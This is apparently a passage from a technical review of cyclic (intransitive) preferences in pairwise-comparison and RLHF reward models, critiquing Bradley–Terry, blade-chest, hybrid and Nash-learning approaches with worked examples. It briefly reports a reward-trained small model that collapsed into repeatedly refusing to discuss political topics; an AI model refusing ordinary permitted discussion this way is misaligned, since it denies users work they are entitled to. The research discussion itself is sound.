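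Some of that improvement cannot come from cycles, because the network gains 1.1 points on SushiA and 0.6 on Election A48, which contain none. Without cycles, items can be scored so that the favourite in every pair has the higher score. No model can therefore predict favourites more accurately than a well-chosen ranking.

The SushiA result is hard to explain. A model that knows only which two items are competing cannot beat a rule that always picks the item with more wins in that pair. The naïve method, which scored 0.6549, should come very close to this limit because it had over 700 training comparisons per pair. The network's higher score of 0.6632 suggests that the data or the evaluation differed from those of Duan and colleagues.

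The Bradley–Terry baseline is also weak. It scores 0.6257 on SushiB, compared with 0.6582 in the earlier paper, which is higher than even the new network's 0.6563. The baseline is lower than in the earlier paper on all four datasets that both papers tested. The papers used different random splits, so their scores can't be compared exactly, but Gu and colleagues trained on half the data instead of a third, which should have raised the baseline's scores. A poorly fitted baseline probably explains part of the network's apparent advantage.

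Many of the standard deviations that Gu and colleagues report are too small to have come from ordinary random splits. Election A48 has 25,848 records, so accuracy on a random 30% of them should vary by about 0.005 from one split to the next, but they report a standard deviation of 0.0001 for every model. Perhaps the splits kept the results of each pair in fixed proportions, or the figures measure something else. In either case, the reported standard deviations are not a reliable guide to the uncertainty.

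One pattern does support a role for cycles. Among the five elections, the network's gain over Bradley–Terry rises steadily with the published share of cyclic loops:

| Election | Cyclic loops | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A48 | 0% | 0.6 |
| A5 | 0.44% | 0.8 |
| A9 | 1.82% | 1.5 |
| A81 | 2.50% | 1.8 |
| A17 | 8.18% | 4.1 |

Five elections is a small sample, and close contests could produce both false cycles and a poor Bradley–Terry ranking. The contests in A17 appear to be the closest, since Bradley–Terry predicts barely better than chance there. But if about 0.6 points of each gain come from fitting, as A48 suggests, the rest of A17's gain is large enough to justify testing its cycles properly.

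### Larger gains in games

The clearest improvements are in games. In *Pokémon*, Gu and colleagues' network gained 7.9 points, and even ordinary blade-chest gained 3.4. Improvement is expected there because the rules contain a cycle in which water beats fire, fire beats grass and grass beats water. In StarCraft II, Lee and Chen's nuclear-norm model gained about five points over Bradley–Terry. The gain in Dota was smaller, at 1.5 points.

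However, a model can predict a game better than a score model does even if the game has no cycles. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, prove that Elo ratings, which give each player one score, can fail to recover the order of players in some simple transitive games. In such games, a more flexible model could predict better just by getting the order right.

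The Street Fighter results are weaker evidence than they appear. The 5,000 matches are random draws from an expert table of each character's chances against every other, although Duan and colleagues describe the data as collected from professional players. Good predictions therefore show that a model can recover the experts' table, but they don't test whether it can predict matches between people. Gu and colleagues' network gains 4.2 points over their own baseline but only 1.7 over Duan and colleagues' Bradley–Terry result. With 1,500 test matches, the sampling error of a single accuracy figure is about 1.3 points.

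Duan and colleagues report mostly tiny gains on human judgements, while Gu and colleagues report larger but less trustworthy ones. Chen and Joachims's blade-chest model, for example, gains at most 0.2 points on SushiA, SushiB, Jester, MovieLens and Election A5 in either paper. It gains more in two of the other elections, 0.7 points in A9 and 1.2 in A17.

### How accuracy can hide a cycle

Duan and colleagues anticipate the objection that the gains are small and answer it with a five-player example. Player 1 loses to players 3 and 5 by two matches to one, the other six recorded pairs all end 10–5, and the results contain two three-player cycles. A ranking that puts player 1 first mispredicts both of player 1's losing pairs but still picks the winner in 62 of the 96 matches, an accuracy of 0.6458. A model that correctly predicts which player wins more often in every pair picks 64 winners, an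 accuracy of 0.6667, so missing both cycles lowers accuracy by only about two percentage points.

The reply is correct about accuracy. If a ranking picks the wrong favourite in a share q of comparisons, and the true favourite wins those with probability p, correcting the mistakes raises accuracy by only q(2p − 1). For example, if the ranking is wrong about a tenth of comparisons and the true favourite wins those 55% of the time, correcting all of them adds one percentage point. Log-loss can also improve when a model's predicted probability becomes more accurate but its predicted favourite stays the same.

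But a cycle may rest on little evidence. In the example, both of player 1's losses come from pairs with only three matches. Even if player 1 had a two-thirds chance of winning each match, it would lose a given three-match series 26% of the time. The example also scores the predictions on the same matches that define the cycles, so it doesn't account for the risk of fitting noise.

The formula also limits how many corrected predictions could account for a small gain. On Jester, the model of Duan et al. gains 0.0007 over Bradley–Terry. If that gain came from correcting predictions where the favourite wins 55% of the time, about 0.7% of comparisons would be affected. Cycles with more lopsided contests would have to be even rarer, unless the model failed to learn them.

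### Pairs taken from rankings and ratings

Most of these datasets also could not have revealed circular preferences in one person. People ranked the sushi and the election candidates, and rated the jokes and films individually. Researchers then converted each person's rankings or ratings into pairs. Someone who ranks A above B and B above C automatically ranks A above C, so each person's pairs are transitive even if separate comparisons would have produced a cycle.

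Any real majority cycle in these data must therefore come from disagreement between people, as in Condorcet's example. If the same mix of people judged every pair, the two-thirds limit on the weakest majority also applies. Modeling such cycles can improve accuracy only a little, because a ranking can already match every majority in the cycle except the weakest.

The lack of cycles in SushiA is thus good evidence that this group has a clear collective order for these ten kinds of sushi, but it is no evidence about whether an individual would choose consistently when offered them two at a time. Testing that requires repeated, separate choices by the same person, as in the laboratory experiments on gambles.

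## What a scalar reward model does with cyclic judgements

The case against scalar reward models usually runs roughly as follows:

1. People's comparisons of a language model's responses contain majority cycles.
2. A model that gives each response one score cannot represent a majority cycle.
3. Training pushes the language model towards the response with the highest score.
4. The language model may therefore settle on a response that most people would reject in favour of another.

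The claim about representation follows from algebra and holds for a network of any size. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) add in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that when there are no ties or majority cycles, some set of scores matches every majority preference, though standard training may not find it. Whether the other premises hold depends on how developers collect comparisons, how hard they train, and what people prefer.

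### Fitting scores to a cycle

Suppose two thirds of people prefer response A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, as with Condorcet's voters. If people compare each pair equally often, each response wins half its comparisons, so the best-fitting scores are equal. The reward model then predicts a 50% chance of either response winning in every pair, and its average loss is log 2, or 0.693. A model that predicted the true probabilities would have an average loss of 0.637.

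Now suppose developers compare A with B and B with C ten times as often as C with A. By symmetry, the scores have the form s, 0 and −s. At the best fit, A's expected number of wins must equal its actual number, so

10σ(s) + σ(2s) = 10 × 2/3 + 1/3

which gives s ≈ 0.52. The true chance that A beats C is 33%, but the fitted model puts it at 74%:

| Relative number of A–B, B–C and C–A comparisons | Scores of A, B and C | Predicted chance that A beats C | Average loss |
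|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 50% | 0.693 |
| 10, 10, 1 | 0.52, 0, −0.52 | 74% | 0.657 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.69, 0, −0.69 | 80% | 0.637 |

When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the item that gets the highest score depends on which pair is rare in the training data. If A–B is the rare pair, B gets the highest score, and if B–C is, C does. Pásztor and colleagues make the same point with one pair left out altogether.

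The average loss improves as the data become less balanced, even though the prediction for A against C gets worse. The loss on that pair alone is 0.993 in the second row, worse than coin tossing, but the pair makes up only one comparison in 21. When nobody compares A with C, the model fits its data perfectly. A test set with the same mix of pairs would not reveal the problem either.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's excess loss into two parts. One part comes from responses that the network cannot distinguish, and the other from comparisons that no set of scores can fit. With equal sampling and a network that can distinguish all three responses, the cycle accounts for all of the excess loss, about 0.06. If the network cannot distinguish A from C, the two together tie with B, because A beats B as often as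 B beats C. The pooled comparisons contain no cycle, but the loss is still 0.693.

Dong and colleagues conclude that a richer representation can make a reward model worse. If the richer representation keeps every distinction the coarser one made, the network can discard the extra detail, so the lowest loss attainable with unlimited data is no higher. Any harm in that case must come from limited data or imperfect training.

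### Average win rates and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that when all pairs are sampled equally often, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks responses by their average probability of beating the others. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below it.

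The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and scores that can take any value. At the best fit, the predicted average win rate of a response a, which is the average of σ(r(a) − r(b)) over all responses b, must equal its actual average win rate. The predicted rate is the same increasing function of r(a) for every response, so a response with a higher actual average win rate always gets a higher score.

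In the earlier example with annotator shares of 45%, 30% and 25%, A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time and C beats A 55% of the time. The average win rates are 57.5% for A, 52.5% for B and 40% for C. The reward model therefore ranks A first and C last, and gives A about a 62% chance of beating C, although most annotators prefer C.

Developers often break the condition on sampling because they draw the responses from a language model, which writes some kinds of response more often than others. In the even cycle, for example, the model might write B half the time and A and C a quarter of the time each. If developers draw two responses independently and discard identical pairs, A–B and B–C each come up twice as often as A–C. The scores of A, B and C become about 0.17, 0 and −0.17, with A first because it beats the most common response.

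*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) defines a similar score directly, as a response's average advantage over a reference model's responses. It treats whatever this score cannot explain as the non-transitive part. In this example, A's score is also 0.17 when advantage is measured in log-odds.

An average win rate doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot that can mention the Pell Grant, a US government grant for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and find the information a small nuisance, so each loses 1 unit of benefit, while each of the other users gains 10 units. Mentioning the grant brings an average benefit of 1.2 units, but 80% of users prefer a response without it, so that response gets the higher score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove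 that no method using only comparisons can always recover the average benefit.

Pooling different kinds of judgement also affects real reward models. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, annotators judged about half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a language model into a harmful response. A reward model trained on the helpfulness judgements scored the harmful response above a safe one for 52% of the prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained on the harmlessness judgements and 25% for one trained on both.

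Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each response a distribution of scores instead of a single number. If the distributions are normal, the response with the higher mean is always more likely to be preferred, so cycles are still impossible. Their other version allows distributions of any shape over a fixed set of values. It could represent weak cycles, like those possible with specially numbered dice, but not a cycle of three responses in which each beats the next two thirds of the time.

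### Overruling a majority without a cycle

A reward model can contradict majorities even when they form a clear ranking, as the fitted scores for Barcelona and St. Gallen did in the Vienna survey. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) gives an example in which A beats B by 3 to 2, A beats C by 3 to 2, and B beats C by 10 to 1. The majorities rank A first, but the Bradley–Terry scores rank B first (0.32 for B, 0 for A and −1.26 for C) because B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

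Noothigattu and colleagues drew random win rates for three items, with A always favoured over B and C, and B over C. The Bradley–Terry ranking differed from the majority ranking in 16.6% of cases. With equal numbers of comparisons, Bradley–Terry ranks items by their average win rate (the Borda rule), which explains this figure. Let x, y and z be the amounts by which the win rates of A over B, A over C and B over C exceed one half. B ranks above A if z is greater than 2x + y, and C ranks above B if x is greater than 2z + y. Each happens in one twelfth of cases, for a total of one sixth.

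Scores fitted this way still place A at least as high as B if A beats B and also does better than B against every other item. Adding a win for A over B also never lowers A's score relative to any other item. Noothigattu and colleagues regard the failure to follow majorities as a trade-off, in which the scores contradict a weak preference in order to match a strong one.

The first of these guarantees can fail when scores depend on features. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies rewards that are a weighted sum of fixed features of a response. It proves that fitting such rewards with the Bradley–Terry loss, or with many similar losses, can rank B above A even if every annotator prefers A. The same weights score every pair, so the fit may reverse a unanimous preference in order to match other pairs better. A network that also learns its features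 has more freedom, so the theorem does not show how often this happens in practice.

Ge and colleagues also prove that their reward models can contradict a majority ranking even when some choice of weights would match it. The earlier result of Noothigattu and colleagues does not require unequal numbers of comparisons, although Ge and colleagues describe it as depending on them. If every pair in the example had the same number of comparisons and kept its win rate, B would win 65% of its comparisons on average and A only 60%.

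More recent results are less discouraging. According to Dong and colleagues, Xiao and others showed in 2025 that reward models follow the majority if a single evaluator labels each comparison. In the simplest case, developers compare every pair once and the answers contain no cycle. The top response then wins all its comparisons, the next wins all but one, and so on, so the scores follow the same order. But a single label may differ from what most people would say. Dong and colleagues also cite a 2026 finding by Hollender and Kraiczy that reweighting the comparisons can make the fitted scores follow both majorities and unanimous preferences.

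### From the highest score to the chosen response

Training does not simply select the response with the highest score. The usual objective also penalises the language model for moving away from a reference model, normally the version from before this stage of training. The best solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the reward:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/τ)

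Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives response y to prompt x, π_ref is the same probability for the reference model, and τ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C equally often and their scores are 0.52, 0 and −0.52:

| τ | A | B | C | Chance that a person prefers C to the model's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 31% | 18% | 53% |
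| 0.1 | 99% | 1% | 0% | 66% |

The model still gives all three responses when the penalty is strong. When the penalty is weak, it almost always gives A, even though nearly two thirds of people would rather have C.

Liu and colleagues say that τ is typically small in practice. Pásztor and colleagues tried values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 and chose 0.001. At that value, a lead of 0.01 in score multiplies the odds of a response over its rival by about 22,000. With equal sampling the true scores are tied, but random variation would still determine the winner, because chance typically separates two scores by about 0.05 even with 1,000 comparisons of each pair.

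These figures assume that training reaches its optimum, and developers usually stop well before that. But Pásztor and colleagues did see a collapse in one small model, with half a billion parameters, that they trained on scalar rewards. It often repeated the same refusal to discuss political topics. Its responses beat the original model's 59% of the time when each model gave one response, but only 34% of the time when each gave five and only the best counted. Reward training can therefore greatly narrow a model's output, but this result does not show that cycles caused the narrowing.

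A cycle also does no harm at this stage if another response beats every response in it. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats them in 53%, 52% and 51% of comparisons. The fourth also has the highest average win rate, so a reward model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair would score it highest. The objection to scalar rewards therefore applies only when there is a cycle among the best responses.

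### How likely cycles are in theory

Liu and colleagues argue that cycles are almost inevitable when there are many responses. For three responses, they drew the shares of the six possible rankings at random and found that about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. This is close to Guilbaud's 8.8% for random rankings, but neither figure is an estimate for real annotators.

Their main theorem concerns a panel of at least three annotators who each rank n responses. The probability of at least one majority cycle in the panel is at least

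1 − c₁ exp(−c₂n)

for some positive constants c₁ and c₂, so it approaches one quickly as n grows. The theorem covers annotators who rank the responses completely at random and also those who follow the Luce model. In the Luce model, each response has a fixed weight λ. An annotator draws the first-ranked response with probability proportional to its weight, then draws the second from the rest in the same way, and so on.

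The theorem is much less of a problem for reward models under the Luce model than it sounds. A randomly chosen annotator ranks i above j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), which is the Bradley–Terry formula. A scalar reward model can therefore exactly represent the preferences of the whole population, which has no majority cycle. Cycles appear because a small panel is a noisy sample of that population. For a fixed set of responses with different weights, the cycles disappear as more annotators are added.

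The theorem does show that majority votes from a small panel are a poor target when there are many responses. With three annotators and n responses, the chance that some response beats all the others is roughly proportional to 1/√n, so a hundred times as many responses makes it about a tenth as likely. Liu and colleagues conclude that training on scalar rewards will fail to represent human preferences effectively. That conclusion would require cycles in the population's preferences, which their Luce model rules out.

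### Cycles in people's judgements of responses

Cycles in a group's preferences can be measured only if the group compares every pair among at least three responses to the same prompt, with enough judgements per pair to rule out chance. Many datasets do not include such comparisons. HH-RLHF, for instance, has only two responses per conversation, so its comparisons contain no closed loop. Circular preferences could still affect a reward model trained on such data, even though nobody could count the cycles within a prompt. For example, people might prefer brief answers to detailed ones on some prompts, detailed answers to friendly ones on others, and friendly answers to brief ones on a third set.

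*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, discussed below, mentions the lack of a curated dataset of intransitive human preferences. The closest substitute comes from Pásztor and colleagues, who used HelpSteer2, in which people rated responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They trained a separate reward model on each attribute, counting lower complexity and verbosity as better. For each prompt, the five models voted on every pair among 20 responses from four language models. The votes contained at least one cycle for 57% of prompts.

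This figure describes five imperfect models, not people. Their accuracy on held-out data ranged from 59% for coherence to 78% for verbosity. One cycle among 20 responses also means little, because 20 responses form 1,140 triples. If the five models had ranked the responses independently at random, about 7% of triples would have been cyclic, or 79 per prompt, and almost every prompt would have had at least one cycle. The observed data had fewer cycles, with none in 43% of prompts.

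Developers may also remove cycles before training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a system that detects inconsistent groups of labels, including cycles and near-ties, and corrects or gives less weight to labels that contradict a trusted reward model. Agreement with human judgement was 93% on objective questions and 84% on subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for human annotation alone. The procedure probably removes many mistakes. But if the trusted model gives each response one score, those scores must contradict at least one link in every cycle, so the procedure would also treat real cycles as errors.

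### Cycles in AI judgements

*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers, measured cycles more directly in language models that act as judges. The judges compared three answers to the same question in pairs. Cycles appeared in 4.7% of these triples for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer judges may differ.

A judge that chose at random would produce cycles in 33% of the study's triples, rather than the usual 25%, because the study leaves out triples in which one answer wins both of the first two comparisons and so cannot be part of a cycle. The rate would be 50% if the study also leaves out triples in which that answer loses both. All three judges were therefore far more consistent than chance.

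Some cycles in AI judgements come from the order in which the judge sees the answers. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) finds that GPT-4o tends to favour whichever response comes first. A judge that always picks the first response will produce a cycle if it sees the pairs as A–B, B–C and C–A. The same study finds fewer cycles when researchers average the judge's possible verdicts, weighted by their probabilities, than when they take only the most likely one. This suggests that some cycles come from turning near-ties into firm choices.

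According to *ELSPR* (2025), AI judges tend to make cyclic judgements when responses are too close in quality to tell apart reliably, or when responses differ in style on several dimensions and the judge prefers whichever is better on most of them. The first kind of cycle matters little for training because the responses are almost equally good, but the second kind could involve large differences in quality.

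Studies also differ in what they count as a violation of transitivity. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), which used Llama 3 models as judges, records a violation whenever a judge prefers A to B and B to C but does not prefer A to C. If the judge can declare a tie, this includes cases where it ties A and C, which are not strict cycles.

Like Condorcet's group of voters, a single language model may make cyclic choices because it uses several consistent rankings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) has a model choose repeatedly between pairs from a fixed set of items. It argues that apparent cycles can arise because the model switches between rankings, and it fits a mixture of rankings to recover them.

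None of these rates can substitute for a human rate. They still matter for training when developers use AI judges to label comparisons, because the reward model is then trained on the judges' cycles instead of people's.

### Whether the highest score is a fair compromise

If the best responses form a cycle, then for each one there is another that most people prefer. A language model that gives a single answer will give one that loses to some alternative, whatever method its developers use. A majority preference for C over A is therefore not enough to show that A was a bad choice.

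A high average win rate is a reasonable basis for choosing a response. In the example with annotator shares of 45%, 30% and 25%, A has the highest average win rate and loses by the smallest margin. Someone who had to give everyone the same response could easily defend choosing A.

This defence is weaker when the averages depend on accidents of data collection. In the even cycle, A won only because the language model often wrote B or because developers seldom compared A with C. The reward model also predicts that A would beat C, so a developer who looks only at the scores has no reason to check for a conflict. Sampling pairs evenly would remove much of the arbitrariness without changing the type of model.

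Another weakness, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, is that annotators can gain by lying. Suppose 40% of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, another 35% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 25% rank them C, A, B. With honest answers and equal sampling, B has the highest average win rate, at 55%, followed by A with 52.5%. The annotators who rank C first rank B last. If they all claim to prefer A to C, A's average rises to 65%, and they get their second choice instead of their last.

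### Whether rewards ought to be transitive

Some researchers consider a transitive score an advantage even when the judgements contain cycles. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* treats transitivity as generally desirable and as a sign of a more capable judge, though it acknowledges that a fully general preference model must allow cycles.

The view that cycles are mistakes is convincing for factual questions. If response A is more accurate than B, and B is more accurate than C, then A is more accurate than C. A judge who disagrees has made a mistake, and fitting one score per response can average such mistakes out. It can do much the same when a single annotator judges inconsistently because the responses are nearly equal.

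The case for a transitive reward is less convincing for questions on which people legitimately disagree. Each of Condorcet's voters has a consistent ranking, so the cycle in their majority preferences is not a mistake that better judgement would correct. A scalar reward model still has to rank one response first or score responses as tied. The result depends on how many annotators hold each view and which pairs they compare. Developers who want a transitive reward for such questions could openly decide whose preferences count and how to weigh them before they fit the scores.

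## Training language models on preferences that may be cyclic

Developers who want to train a language model on cyclic preferences need a preference model that can represent a cycle and a rule for what the language model should answer when every response loses to some other response. The modeling problem is largely solved, but comparison data cannot determine which rule to use.

### Networks that read both responses

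The most direct way to represent a cycle is to train a network to predict which of two responses people prefer, given the prompt and both responses together. Its prediction for A against C does not depend on its predictions for A against B and B against C, so it can represent any cycle. Its predictions can also be inconsistent when the order changes. For example, it can give whichever response comes first a 55% chance of winning. Running the network in both orders and subtracting the results, as Gu and colleagues do with their vectors, removes this inconsistency but doubles the computation.

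The number of evaluations is a bigger drawback. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates that ranking K responses takes on the order of K² evaluations. There are K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 10 for five responses, 190 for 20 and 4,950 for 100. A scalar reward model scores each response only once. A knockout tournament could find a single winner in K − 1 comparisons, but if the best responses form a cycle, the winner depends on how the responses are paired.

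### The general preference model

The general preference model, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoids most of this cost. A language model reads the prompt and one response y and produces a short vector v(y). The log-odds that y beats another response y′ are

M(y,y′) = v(y)ᵀ W v(y′)

where W is a fixed skew-symmetric matrix. Ranking K responses takes K runs of the language model. The remaining K² calculations involve only short vectors and cost almost nothing.

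This is the interaction term aᵀΣb of Duan et al., with Σ fixed at W and the strength term removed. With four numbers per response, it becomes

M(y,y′) = (v₁v₂′ − v₂v₁′) + (v₃v₄′ − v₄v₃′)

so each bracket is a blade-chest term with one blade number and one chest number. As the comparison with blade-chest showed, fixing Σ costs nothing when the vectors are free. In the version that Huang and colleagues use, all vectors have length 1, and a small network reads the prompt and sets a non-negative weight for each bracket. Σ is therefore the same for all responses to one prompt but can vary between prompts.

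With two numbers per response, the model cannot represent a fourth response that beats all three members of a cycle, the same limit as in one-dimensional blade-chest without strengths. This is awkward because a prompt may have one excellent answer and several weaker ones that form a cycle.

### A separate score for the ranking

Huang and colleagues address this by adding a scalar reward r:

M(y,y′) = r(y) − r(y′) + v(y)ᵀ W v(y′)

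They call this the hybrid reward-cyclic model. It has the same form as blade-chest with strengths, except that a language model computes all the numbers. A response that is better than all the others can have a higher r.

Longer vectors would also allow such a response, but the paper claims that for any fixed length, some cycle rules it out. The proof does not establish this, because its example places the same circle of responses in every pair of coordinates, when one pair could hold the whole circle and leave the others free. The claim is still correct if the model must match exact probabilities. Rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock with ten equally lopsided contests uses all the coordinates of a four-number model, and a newcomer's log-odds against the five items must then sum to zero, so it cannot beat all five. A separate score removes this limit if it can grow large enough, but the published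 model clips the score r to a fixed range to keep training stable.

As in blade-chest, the interaction term can also make some responses better than others overall, unless the vectors of the possible responses to each prompt average to zero. In a trained model with two-dimensional vectors, Huang and colleagues found an average of about (0.13, −0.51), which has a length of 0.53. The length would be 1 if all the vectors were identical. They acknowledge that the interaction term may therefore contain some of the ranking.

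### Tests of the hybrid model

Huang and colleagues tested whether the models could learn a cycle and a dominant response together, using artificial preferences built from a dataset with four rated responses per prompt. They chose three responses that formed a cycle, each beating the next on a different quality, such as honesty or helpfulness, and a fourth that beat all three. Accuracy first rose from 50% to about 75% as the models learned that the fourth response always wins, then towards 100% as they learned the cycle. The hybrid model completed the first stage faster than the general preference model with four numbers and ended with higher accuracy.

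The general preference model with two numbers failed. Two numbers can represent a cycle on its own, but not a cycle and a response that beats all its members, so this model could get at most five of the six pairs right. Huang and colleagues, however, describe the result as a failure to capture cycles. The researchers created these cycles themselves, so the test shows only what each model can learn when cycles are certain to exist.

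They also trained the models on an existing preference dataset and tested them on RewardBench 2, a benchmark where most questions involve picking the best of four responses. The table shows average accuracy over six subject areas for models trained starting from two small 2024 language models.

| Preference model | Numbers per response | Gemma 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 1 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
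| General preference model | 2 | 55.3% | 70.1% |
| General preference model | 4 | 56.4% | 69.7% |
| Hybrid | 2 + 1 | 57.6% | 71.0% |
| Hybrid | 4 + 1 | 57.1% | 70.7% |

The hybrid model's largest gains over the best alternative are 1.2 and 0.9 percentage points. Judging from the published percentages, each area has between about 100 and 500 questions, which would give each average a sampling error of about 1.2 or 1.3 points. The differences between the models are somewhat more certain because they answered the same questions, but the paper reports no repeated training runs. Huang and colleagues emphasise the hybrid model's results on questions with several equally good answers. All the percentages in that area are multiples of 1/102, so the lead over the best alternative appears to be a single question for each language model.

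These gains probably do not come from cycles. A benchmark that asks for the best response has a transitive target, which a single score can represent perfectly. Network size does not explain the gains either, because all the models share the same language model and differ only in small output layers. Increasing the vectors from two numbers to four made the hybrid model slightly worse in both cases. The extra outputs may make training easier, or the differences may be mostly noise. For instance, removing the unit-length rule from the larger Llama version raised its score to 71.3%, above every model in the table. A useful control would be a model with the same extra outputs, combined so that they could not produce a cycle.

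### A policy that no other policy beats

When preferences are cyclic, even a perfect preference model does not determine which response to give. In 2024, Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback as a way to choose. It treats a language model as a policy that gives each response with some probability. One policy's win rate against another is the chance that a person prefers a random response from the first to a random response from the second. Nash learning looks for the policy whose lowest win rate against any opponent is as high as possible. This lowest win rate cannot exceed one half, because every policy ties with itself. A standard theorem of game theory guarantees that some policy reaches one half, which means that no other policy beats it on average.

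If one response beats all the others, the Nash policy always gives it. In the even cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A two thirds of the time each, let a, b and c be the probabilities of the three responses. The policy's win rates are

- against A: ½ + (c − b)/6
- against B: ½ + (a − c)/6
- against C: ½ + (b − a)/6

These are all at least one half only if c ≥ b, a ≥ c, and b ≥ a, so a, b, and c must each equal one third.

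In the earlier uneven cycle, 45% of annotators rank A first, 30% B and 25% C, and the majorities are 70% for A over B, 75% for B over C and 55% for C over A. The same calculation gives probabilities of 50% for A, 10% for B and 40% for C. Each response's probability is proportional to how far the majority between the other two exceeds 50%, which is 25 points for A, 5 for B and 20 for C.

C has the lowest average win rate, at 40%, but appears four times as often as B because it beats A. Without C, a policy that gave A half the time would lose to one that always gave A.

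### Randomised answers and small errors

Pásztor and colleagues object that random answers are undesirable where people need consistency. Someone who asks the same question twice may get conflicting answers. The guarantee also holds only before an answer is drawn. Once the model has answered C, 75% of people would rather have had B, though a deterministic policy would have the same problem.

Nash learning also depends heavily on the preference model's accuracy. If the model estimated that C beats A 60% of the time instead of 55%, the shares would change to about 45%, 18% and 36%. If it estimated 49%, A would appear to beat both other responses, and the policy would always choose A. Even 400 comparisons of A with C would leave a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, and most pairs of responses to real prompts have no human comparisons.

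Testing with the preference model used in training can also hide these errors. Pásztor and colleagues applied Nash learning to the small language model from their reward experiment. Their preference model favoured the Nash-trained version over the original 72% of the time and over the reward-trained version 61% of the time. But that model had also supplied the training signal, so these figures measure how well training fitted the language model to the preference model and don't show whether people would agree.

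### Training by self-play

Developers usually approximate the Nash policy through self-play, in which a language model competes with itself. In one common method, the model writes several responses to each prompt, and the preference model estimates how often each would beat the others. Training then raises the probability of responses that win often:

π_new(y) ∝ π_old(y) exp(η × win rate of y against π_old)

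where η controls the size of the step. Huang and colleagues used five responses per prompt and three rounds of training. With only five responses, a network that reads pairs would need 10 evaluations in place of five, so the saving from separate vectors is modest.

When preferences form a cycle, this update keeps changing direction. If the model answers A too often, C becomes the most successful response, and once C is common, B becomes the most successful. The basic guarantee therefore applies to the average of the policies over many rounds, while developers normally keep the last one. Koriyama and Liang explain that the known methods for getting the last policy to converge quickly penalize moving away from the current policy. Training then requires sampling from a blend of two language models, which is difficult to do exactly.

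Huang and colleagues also vary the preference model during self-play. In round t, they multiply the scalar part by 1 + 1/√t and the vector part by 1 − 1/√t. The vector part therefore has a weight of 0 in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third, while the scalar part's weight falls from 2 to 1.58. They then measured how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's responses to those of GPT-4 Turbo, with an adjustment for length:

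| Training signal, from Gemma 2B | After round 1 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 37.4% | 40.1% |
| General preference model | 35.9% | 40.3% |
| Hybrid, fixed weights | 39.7% | 43.0% |
| Hybrid, changing weights | 40.3% | 44.8% |

The hybrid model with changing weights did best. It led Bradley–Terry by three points in the first round, but the vector part had no weight in that round, so the lead cannot come from training on cycles. It may come from a better scalar score, or from doubling that score, which makes the predicted preferences stronger. When Llama 3.1 8B supplied the preferences, the hybrid with fixed weights and Bradley–Terry both finished at 40.6%, and a schedule that gave the vector part more weight early on finished at 38.7%.

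### A second answer that responds to the first

Pásztor and colleagues replace the simultaneous contest with a sequential one, called a Stackelberg game. A Leader gives a response, and a Follower sees it and tries to give a better one. In a cycle, the Follower's best reply is C to A, A to B, and B to C. The Leader therefore chooses the response that loses by the least. In the even cycle, all three are equally good. In the uneven one, A loses by the least, so the Leader always gives A.

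This removes the randomness, and the second answer can help a user who rejects the first. In the even cycle, a user has a 67% chance of seeing their favourite within two answers and is certain to see it within three. Independent draws from the Nash policy give 56% and 70%. However, much of this advantage comes from not repeating an answer, and a random policy that excluded its earlier answers would do equally well in the even cycle.

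The Follower may also make the wrong second choice, because it responds to the population's preferences without taking into account that this user rejected the first answer. In the uneven cycle, it offers C after A, and 70% of users see their favourite within two answers. Offering B instead would raise this to 75%, because more of the remaining users rank B first. Repeated improvement does not lead to a best answer either. A majority prefers C to A, B to C and A to B, so the third step returns to the start.

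In the experiment with the small language model, the Follower's response beat the Leader's in 60.5% of the preference model's comparisons. Special training mattered because the reward-trained model usually made its own responses worse when asked to improve them. The method requires one extra response per question. In a larger trial with an eight-billion-parameter model, the second response did better than the first in an AI judge's comparisons but followed checkable instructions less often (62% compared with 72%).

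### A chain of revisions

Koriyama and Liang propose revising a response repeatedly. If the current response is x, the next one is y with probability

P(x,y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(U(x,y))

where π_ref is the reference model and U(x,y) measures how strongly people prefer y to x. After many revisions, the chance of each response settles at a fixed value, which becomes the policy. In the even cycle, with a reference model that gives all three responses equally often, the result is one third each.

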